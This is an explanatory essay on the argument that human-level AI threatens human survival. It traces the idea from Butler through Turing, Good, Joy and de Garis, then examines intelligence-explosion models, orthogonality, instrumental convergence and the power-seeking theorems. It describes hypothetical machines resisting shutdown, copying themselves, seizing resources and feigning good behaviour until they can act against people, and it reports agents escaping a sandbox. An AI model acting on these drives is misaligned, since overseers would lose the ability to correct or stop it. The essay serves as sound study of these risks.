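# Thinking machines as a threat to human survival, and the case for keeping them below a dangerous level of intelligence

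## The claim and where it came from

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a machine able to think as well as a person would endanger the human species. They conclude that people should keep machines below that level of intelligence until someone has worked out how to live safely with smarter ones. A reader could accept this prediction but think a limit hopeless because no government could enforce it, or find talk of extinction far-fetched but want a limit anyway, for instance to protect people's jobs. The historian Michael Bess has argued for both the prediction and the limit.

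The prediction that a machine as intelligent as a person would threaten human survival needs an extra premise, because the world already contains some eight billion minds at that level and one more would not obviously threaten the others. The extra premise is usually that the machine would soon surpass the human level, or that its makers could copy it by the million. The first writers to make the claim, from 1863 onwards, supplied quite different premises, and several of them never proposed a limit on machine intelligence.

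### The terms

A *thinking machine* is a computer system, with or without a robot body, that reasons and plans across many kinds of task. An assistant that can debug software, plan a journey and draft a contract qualifies, but a program that only plays chess does not. *Human-level AI* matches competent people at nearly all intellectual work, including jobs as different as accounting and chemistry. *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. AlphaZero, a 2017 Google program, taught itself Go and surpassed human players within hours, but it was not a superintelligence because it could only play board games.

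An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A plague that killed one person in ten would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would, even if no one died when it took power.

*Agency* is the capacity to form plans and carry them out in the world, and it comes in degrees. A program that answers questions about flights has very little. The same program has much more if it is given a bank card, a web browser and an instruction to get its owner to Rome by Friday.

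Present-day AI systems acquire their abilities through training, a long automatic adjustment of the numbers inside them to fit large amounts of data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If a company runs 1,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Half as many chips would take 200 days to reach the same total. An outsider can count operations much more easily than measure how well a machine thinks, although the count is not itself a measure of ability.

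### Intelligence, consciousness and power

In this debate, intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. Power is the ability to decide what happens to others. A being can easily have a lot of one and little of another. A genius in solitary confinement has almost no power, and a mouse presumably feels pain even though it isn't good at planning.

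People sometimes confuse the question of whether machines can be conscious with the question of whether they can be dangerous. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) recalled hearing Ray Kurzweil and John Searle argue in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. His reply matters a great deal to anyone hoping to live on as a robot, but it doesn't address the worry about what robots will do.

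In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Kevin Warwick (1997), professor of cybernetics at Reading University in England, argued that machines can become more intelligent than people even if they are never conscious in the way people are. A former colleague at Reading thought Warwick's forecasts were wrong but agreed that the danger does not depend on consciousness. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he argued that computers lack genuine understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. His argument about understanding relied on Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program correctly answers questions about Chinese stories without understanding them. He also wrote that such limited machines might threaten humanity's future as autonomous weapons that draw each other into an escalating fight. That seems right, because a program that can give good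 answers without understanding can presumably produce good battle plans without it too.

It is harder to show that intelligence would give machines power. Warwick argued that people dominate many stronger and faster animals through intelligence, and that a more intelligent machine would therefore dominate people. Andrew (1999) reviewed the revised edition of Warwick's book in *In the Mind of the Machine* and objected that Warwick more or less equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes the conclusion close to a tautology. He also thought Warwick was wrong to compare machines with humans alone. Breakaway machines would face human brains working together with the machines that stayed loyal, which makes a takeover look less likely.

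Warwick conceded that a network with no physical means of acting could at most run the banks, the stock exchange and trade. But control of the banks would already give it a great deal of power. He argued that people would depend on the machines too much to switch them off. Nobody can switch off the internet, he said, and a country that switched off its military systems would be exposed to its enemies.

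Joy found a fuller version of this thought in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. He condemned Kaczynski's crimes but felt obliged to confront his reasoning. Kaczynski argued that people could lose control to machines without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions worked out better, and eventually the system would be so complicated that turning it off would amount to suicide.

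### Butler's two bans

The claim predates the computer. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler published in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, applied the theory of evolution to machinery less than four years after Darwin had published it. Butler wrote that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal had developed. He argued that people did for machines what natural selection does for living things, by keeping and improving the useful ones. People were also steadily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to serve machines as intellect had served people. He predicted that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race.

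Butler did not expect the machines to kill anyone. He thought people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably better off than before, because the machines would need them as stokers, mechanics and builders. He recognized that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without human help, but he thought that day was very remote. Whether his future counts as an existential catastrophe is debatable, but it qualifies under the definition above if people, though alive and well fed, have permanently lost any say in what happens next.

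After describing this rather comfortable servitude, Butler demanded "war to the death" against it. He wrote that people should destroy every machine, and that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how far he was joking. The same letter contains a footnote on the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe, but in a later preface to his novel *Erewhon* he regretted that reviewers had taken its chapters on machines for an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd.

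In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872, the ban has become a cut-off based on age. The Erewhonians kept only machinery that had been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they had reached through a series of compromises. They destroyed the rest and forbade all further invention. A professor had persuaded them to do this in a treatise. In the extracts reprinted in *The Book of Machines*, he insists that he fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any machine now in existence, and he wants that movement "checked while we can still check it". To do this, he would destroy the more advanced machines already in use, though he admits that they are harmless.

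This is recognisably the modern proposal to set the limit below the point of danger, and to set it early because later may be too late. In Butler's story, imposing the limit involved a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that was said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists fought it with new weapons invented during the war. The professor relies more on consciousness than he needs to, since his argument about speed would stand without it. He says that a mollusc has little consciousness but far more conscious life came later, so the fact that present machines have little consciousness offers no security.

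### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, took up Butler's idea in two radio talks. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May that year, he called the prospect of thinking machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote" (quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*). He thought that if thinking machines came at all, they would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

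The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), was for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. He did not propose destroying machines, as the Erewhonians had. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

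I. J. Good, another British mathematician, supplied the missing mechanism in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it could design still better machines, which would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control but, like Turing, proposed no limit on machine intelligence.

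### A treaty, a renunciation and a war

Calls for a limit on machine intelligence returned at the end of the twentieth century. According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997), Warwick had already built robots with the brain power of a wasp, would soon build robots with that of a cat, and thought that robots could equal people within ten years. No machine had done so by 2007. The Independent reported a longer forecast from him, in which a computer would match some human thinking within fifty years and machines might take over by the end of the twenty-first century.

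The ladder is a bigger problem than the dates, because it rests on the assumptions that wasps, cats and humans stand on one scale and that engineering moves up it at a steady pace. Warwick's actual robots, called the Seven Dwarfs, could avoid obstacles, look for a recharging station and learn in elementary ways. Andrew thought Warwick greatly underestimated the gap between these abilities and biological adaptation.

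The publisher said Warwick was urgently calling for an "anti-proliferation treaty", a term that recalls nuclear diplomacy. But in his own newspaper article, printed the day after the book came out, Warwick offered no such hope and ended by telling readers to enjoy being top dog while it lasted.

Joy examined what a limit would involve in much more detail. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, so his essay was hard to dismiss as the work of someone hostile to technology. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought intelligent robots were possible by the same date, and called a robot that could copy itself only a small step beyond. He worried most about copying, including by engineered organisms and nanotechnology (devices built atom by atom), because a bomb explodes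 only once, while a single release of something that copies itself can get out of hand. He also thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

His remedy was "relinquishment": people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which was followed by international conventions against biological and chemical weapons in 1972 and 1993. He acknowledged that relinquishment would be harder to verify in robotics than in nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests could be detected by their radioactivity, and military and civilian nuclear work were reasonably easy to tell apart. Robotics is a commercial field, and forbidden research would look much like permitted research, so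 inspectors would have to intrude on private companies on an unprecedented scale. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply posted the next month, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. It seems at least as serious a problem that Joy wanted to restrict whole fields of research but named no level of machine intelligence at which the work should stop.

In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains, had already considered a worldwide ban on developing "artilects" (his word for artificial intellects) beyond an agreed level. He doubted that any body short of a world state could enforce it, because each military power would fear that the other side was building cleverer robot soldiers. He also asked whether such a ban should last for ever, or whether people might have a duty to let a higher form of mind come into being.

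By 2005, when de Garis published *The Artilect War*, his doubt had become a prediction. In a later summary of the book, he forecast a war late in this century that he expected to kill billions. It would be fought between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the species. The Terrans would have to strike first, because it would be too late once the artilects existed.

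The numbers behind this are weak. De Garis assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and that each connection signals at about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He calculated that a hand-held device storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, and so put the artilect 10²⁴ times above the human level. But that ratio compares speeds and is a poor measure of intelligence. He half admitted this when he remarked that the best supercomputers were nearing the brain's speed and were still far from intelligent. He got the death toll by extending the trend in deaths from the Napoleonic wars through the two world wars, which cannot show that this quarrel would ever start a war.

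When de Garis asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He called himself deeply ambivalent too, and was directing an artificial-brain project in China as he wrote. One of the questions he expected the public to ask was "Should humanity place an upper limit on robot and artificial brain intelligence?", but he offered no proposal in response.

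In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated software environment and hacked another company. In bills and public statements that year, lawmakers and companies argued over how far AI development should go.

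## Whether human-level machines would soon become far smarter

Fears about human-level machines usually rest on I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would build better ones, which would build better ones still. Each improvement would make the next easier, and this *intelligence explosion* would carry machines far beyond human ability.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) welcomed the prospect, claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But his argument doesn't show that machines would soon become far smarter. If a machine designs better than any person, it can build a better machine than people could have built. The gains might still be small and shrink with each new machine, or each machine might take decades to build.

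### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the argument precise enough that a critic would have to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, which is a very demanding standard for superintelligence. He had three premises:

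1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.

It follows from these premises that AI++, a machine far smarter than humans, is coming. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so the argument doesn't require a sudden change. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build more intelligent ones. War, lack of interest or deliberate prevention might stop them. Someone who wants to ban such machines can therefore accept the whole argument, since an effective ban would be a form of deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to go on.

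The philosopher David Chalmers argued that people could build human-level AI. One of his reasons was that the brain seems to be a physical machine, which people could eventually imitate in software. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. In 2010 he said human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

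Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't have smarter children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain in software has the same drawback, because a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, looks more extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

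The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth improvement takes the total past a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold long enough to reach that level. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than they were at the start, however many generations they go through.

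Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with an example. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of generations. He also thought that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections seem right. The thesis may still be true, but Chalmers gave little evidence for it.

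### A simple model of growth

The proportionality thesis is about generations, and anyone trying to respond to an explosion would want to know about months. The simplest equation that brings in time is:

dI/dt = c × Iʳ

Here I is the machines' ability and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c sets the initial pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly further progress depends on current ability. Suppose I is the number of human researchers whose work the machines could do.

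Each doubling of I takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If r is 0, I grows by the same amount every year, however able the machines are. If r is between 0 and 1, abler machines speed up progress, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives a definite date at which I becomes infinite, which is called hyperbolic growth.

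| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years |
| ½ | 1.41 times as long | about 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so if r is above 1, the equation must fail at some point. The important question is whether it fails just above the human level or far beyond it.

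Some well-known forecasts of an explosion assume that r is above 1. Chalmers quotes a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work and that the researchers are computer programs. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This is the r = 2 row of the table. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate. Thorstad describes a similar model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Exponential growth is much slower. Thorstad notes that with a doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years.

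The value of r also depends on how one measures ability. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, a list of doubts about the intelligence explosion, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) observed that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. This complicates the arguments of both sides, as discussed later.

Michael Bess's *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* imagines a humanoid robot that examines its own body and software, improves them, and then repeats the process with its improved mind. The third round takes about half as long as the first. If each round shortens by the same ratio, it takes 1/√2, or about 71%, as long as the one before it. Even infinitely many rounds would then take only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 3.4, times as long as the first. If the first round takes four weeks, the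 third takes two weeks, the fifteenth takes just over five hours, and the whole series takes less than fourteen weeks.

If each round instead takes 10% longer than the last, the tenth takes about 2.4 times as long as the first, and the fiftieth about 107 times as long. If the first round again takes four weeks, fifty rounds take about 89 years. The robot would never finish an endless series of such rounds, and no explosion follows, because each improvement makes the next one slower.

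Growth could still be fast for a while. Bess didn't specify how much each round adds. If each one doubled the robot's ability, ten rounds would make it a thousand times more able in about fifteen months, even with the 10% delays. So r below 1 means there is no runaway, but people might still have very little time to react.

Bess assumed that the rounds get shorter because the robot gets smarter and more dexterous. But a robot that rebuilds its body also has to make the parts, and thinking faster won't make metal cool faster. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that AI systems will do AI research and so help to create better AI systems, in a loop that could drive an explosion. For the foreseeable future, they expect these systems to do the same kinds of research as human researchers, rather than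 edit their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Why progress might not stop at the human level

Speed is one large advantage a human-level machine might have over a person, even if it thought no better. A machine that thought as well as a good scientist but ten times as fast would do ten years' thinking in one. Walsh answers that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Adapting an idea of the writer Vernor Vinge, he says that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. That is a good reply to the claim that faster chips will turn a weak system into a strong one. It is less convincing for a machine that can already do research, because a researcher usually gets further in ten years than in one.

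The other advantage is that machines can be copied. A human scientist takes decades to raise and educate, but a company that owns one machine scientist can run as many copies as its chips allow. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, discussed this possibility in 1985, and Chalmers calls it a "population explosion". Shah and colleagues, more cautiously, think that merely automating current human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

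Machines might also come to think better than people. In its planning, Google DeepMind assumes there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI abilities will keep advancing after they match those of the most capable humans. Shah and colleagues offer three kinds of support for this assumption.

Machines have already passed the best humans at some tasks. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By 2024 the best chess program had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 3,643, against a human record of 2,882 set by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. With a gap that large, the program should score about 98.8% against Carlsen at his peak. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins more accurately than any scientist.

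Shah and colleagues then point to the growing breadth of AI systems. Deep Blue could only play chess, while later systems translate, write code and interpret images. They cite OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, which ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and did as well as the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. The researchers expect general systems to become superhuman at more and more tasks if they keep improving.

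Finally, they looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at the human level and found none. They admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal", since a failed search proves little. But they add that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike human ones, which makes human limits less likely to apply to them. AlphaZero, for example, had no human games to imitate.

This is good evidence that machine intelligence doesn't have a limit exactly at the human level, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Chess programs passed people decades ago and have kept improving, but being good at chess doesn't help them design better chess programs.

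### Limits and tipping points

In 2016 Walsh expected machines to surpass people in thirty or forty years, but he disputes that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. One of his reasons is that intelligence may have limits. Physical laws constrain any thinking machine, and complex systems sometimes have limits that nobody would have guessed from those laws. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 on the stable relationships in a human social group, estimated from primate brain size. He concedes that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit, but says there is equally little reason to think that the limit lies far above it.

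Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound on intelligence. His view seems more plausible than Walsh's neutral one. Unlike a data centre, a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food. The chess ratings also show that in at least one demanding activity, the human record was far below what was possible.

Walsh's argument from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires, has a similar weakness. He points out that some problems have no general method of solution, and that the work needed for others grows so fast with their size that even exponential improvements in computers can't keep up. This is true, but people can't solve these problems either, and a machine could outthink everyone alive without solving them. Computers already beat the best human players at chess, for example, though they can't examine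 every possible game.

He makes a stronger objection when he asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. He says people are nothing special on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and even if they can build a machine smarter than themselves, it may not be smart enough to start a runaway. The tipping point could be much higher. Chalmers allows that it could also be lower, since a system well below the human level overall could start the process if it could improve itself. The objection therefore weakens the prediction of an explosion at exactly the human level, but a machine just below that level could still be dangerous.

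### Whether clever machines would be good at AI research

Walsh distinguishes being intelligent at a task from being able to improve one's intelligence at it, and considers this one of his strongest arguments. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but none of those systems had improved deep learning itself, and people had made every advance in the algorithms. He adds that learning algorithms often reach a level of performance on a task that further tweaking doesn't raise. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn better.

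Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, report a related objection that present systems are relatively simple mathematical objects that improve when engineers add more data, which doesn't seem likely to lead to self-improvement. They reply that some new development could create a self-improving system at once. But this only shows that self-improvement is possible, which few critics deny.

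Chalmers gives a better reply, that the argument doesn't need general intelligence, only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, and better programmers build still better programmers, then programming ability explodes. Walsh's speech recognisers couldn't help to build better ones because recognising speech plays no part in writing a learning algorithm, but an AI system that writes software has a skill that AI researchers use every day.

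An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it left the machines no better at science, war or persuasion. Chalmers regards it as an open question how strongly programming ability is connected to these other abilities. He expects the link to be indirect. A machine that is brilliant at designing AI systems may be bad at military strategy, but it could probably build another system that is good at it.

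### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's most important objection is that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are deeper and more wary. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got over forty approved medicines for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, only by using vastly more labour and money. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, since the problem gets harder whoever works on it.

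He is surely right that the difficulty would rise, but how fast it rises matters. From 1971 to 2014, chips went through roughly 21 doublings, while the effort required rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. Suppose AI research followed the same pattern, and each doubling in the machines' ability also doubled the research effort they could supply. The next doubling would need 14% more effort, and 100% more would be available. It would take only 57% as long as the previous one, so r would be about 1.8, well within the explosive range. The effort put into chips grew only because companies hired more people and spent more money. A machine researcher is a product of its own research, so the effort could grow by itself.

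This calculation depends heavily on both suppositions, and Thorstad gives evidence against the first. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence grows this slowly as its ingredients increase, an intelligence explosion would require an even faster explosion in those ingredients.

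Walsh's quibble about scales applies here because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody knows which of these scales, if either, is the right one for skill at AI research. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to distrust anyone who assumes that r is above 1, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

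Thorstad also argues that sustained growth through many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so its supporters need to provide extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth, he notes, often flattens out. In 1960 researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations projection he cites instead has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

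But world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 before the growth slowed. Machine ability could likewise level off long before Chalmers's AI++ and still leave people far behind. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism from philosophers, takes roughly this middle position. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

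### Chips and experiments

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is easier to test against the way AI companies work. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process goes only ten times faster. In AI research, experiments are the obvious candidate for the part that can't speed up, because a researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train something to find out whether it works. If a project takes ten days of thinking and programming followed by twenty days of waiting for an experiment, machine researchers who did the first part instantly would cut it from thirty days to twenty, making research only one and a half times as fast.

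Copying doesn't avoid this, because the copies run on chips too. A company with a fixed stock of chips that creates a million machine researchers will have to take some of the computing power for them from its experiments. Getting more chips means mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Thorstad allows that machines might speed these things up, but not all of them by a factor of thousands overnight.

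Cleverer researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. They can choose more informative experiments, stop hopeless ones early and try ideas on small models first. More efficient training methods would also let them do more with each chip. Chalmers grants that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, though he expects the foreseeable supply of energy to last for many generations of machines. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and the shortage of them seems to be the best reason to expect AI research to speed up less than the number of machine researchers suggests.

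### What AI research looked like in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to doubt the exact figure. But the rise is large enough that some of it is probably real.

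Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if the other 74% took as long as before. This is a rough estimate, because Claude presumably also helps with work it doesn't lead. It is consistent with the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration, though that finding is also self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

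So an explosion does not seem to have begun by then. This is weaker evidence about the next few years than it might appear, because the speed-up from automation comes late. If machines did half of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest acceleration, then a huge one as machines took over the last few tasks. But machines may be unable to take over some of those tasks, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, which would limit the acceleration.

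## Whether a smarter machine would act against people

A machine far smarter than people would threaten them only if it had some reason to act against them. Most writers who worry about this expect the reason to be *misalignment* rather than hatred. A misaligned machine pursues goals other than those its makers intended, and these writers expect that people would be in its way. They argue that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and that most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.

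### Clever machines with silly goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first claim the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like axes at right angles. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a hypothetical machine whose only final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake) is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine could master physics because physics helps it make paperclips, without ever evaluating whether paperclips are worth having. Bostrom thought a goal like this would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

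Bostrom, like others in this debate, uses "intelligence" only for skill at reaching goals. In this sense, a machine could be very intelligent and still pursue a goal that many people feel a really intelligent being would see as pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures but is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner. Bostrom adds that even if some moral truths would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to grasp them.

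The thesis only concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for inferring from it the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because car makers could build cars without brakes, but we can infer very little from that about how many cars on the road have none. Bostrom himself says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't settle how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. The thesis removes one reason for comfort, the hope that wisdom comes automatically with intelligence, but it doesn't show that anything will go wrong.

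### Why a chess robot might resist the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect trouble even from AI systems with harmless goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless their makers deliberately counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so by its own standards it should prevent that. More computing power would improve its chess, so it should also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

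Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. His list includes survival, better reasoning, better technology, more resources and keeping one's present goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop its owners from changing that goal to collecting stamps, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

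Giving a machine a modest goal might not stop it from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to repeatedly check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine might keep going if checking had no downside and it had nothing more useful to do. He allows that gathering resources may not always be worth the effort, and says the presence of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

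He also warns that a machine might treat people well for as long as this served its goal, then act against them once it expected to achieve that goal better without them. If so, years of good behaviour by a weak machine would be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) reads Omohundro as describing AIs of the kind that already exist. On that reading he would be wrong about ordinary chess programs, since AlphaZero, for example, has no move for protecting its power supply. Omohundro's robot has to know that it exists, that it runs on electricity and that people can cut the power. His argument applies much better to machines that reason about the wider world, such as an assistant that manages a company's email and may well come across a message about its own replacement.

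### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of this argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a numerical reward. The reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. An optimal agent always acts to collect as much reward as it can over time.

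Suppose a machine has to choose between an off state, which it can never leave, and a room with two states. In the room, it can stay in either state forever or move between them. If it maximizes only long-run reward, it will go to whichever of the three states has the highest reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. If the room had 999 states, staying on would be best in 999 out of every 1,000 assignments.

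Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Roughly, if the options on one side include a relabelled copy of those on the other, then the side with more options is optimal for at least as many reshufflings of the rewards as the other side. This holds whatever reward function one starts with. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

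Here s is the agent's state, R(s) is the reward there, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much future rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting in s, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. State A has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

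Their most familiar example is the video game Pac-Man. They kept the rules but dropped the usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the usual score, so nobody has to program the agent to avoid ghosts.

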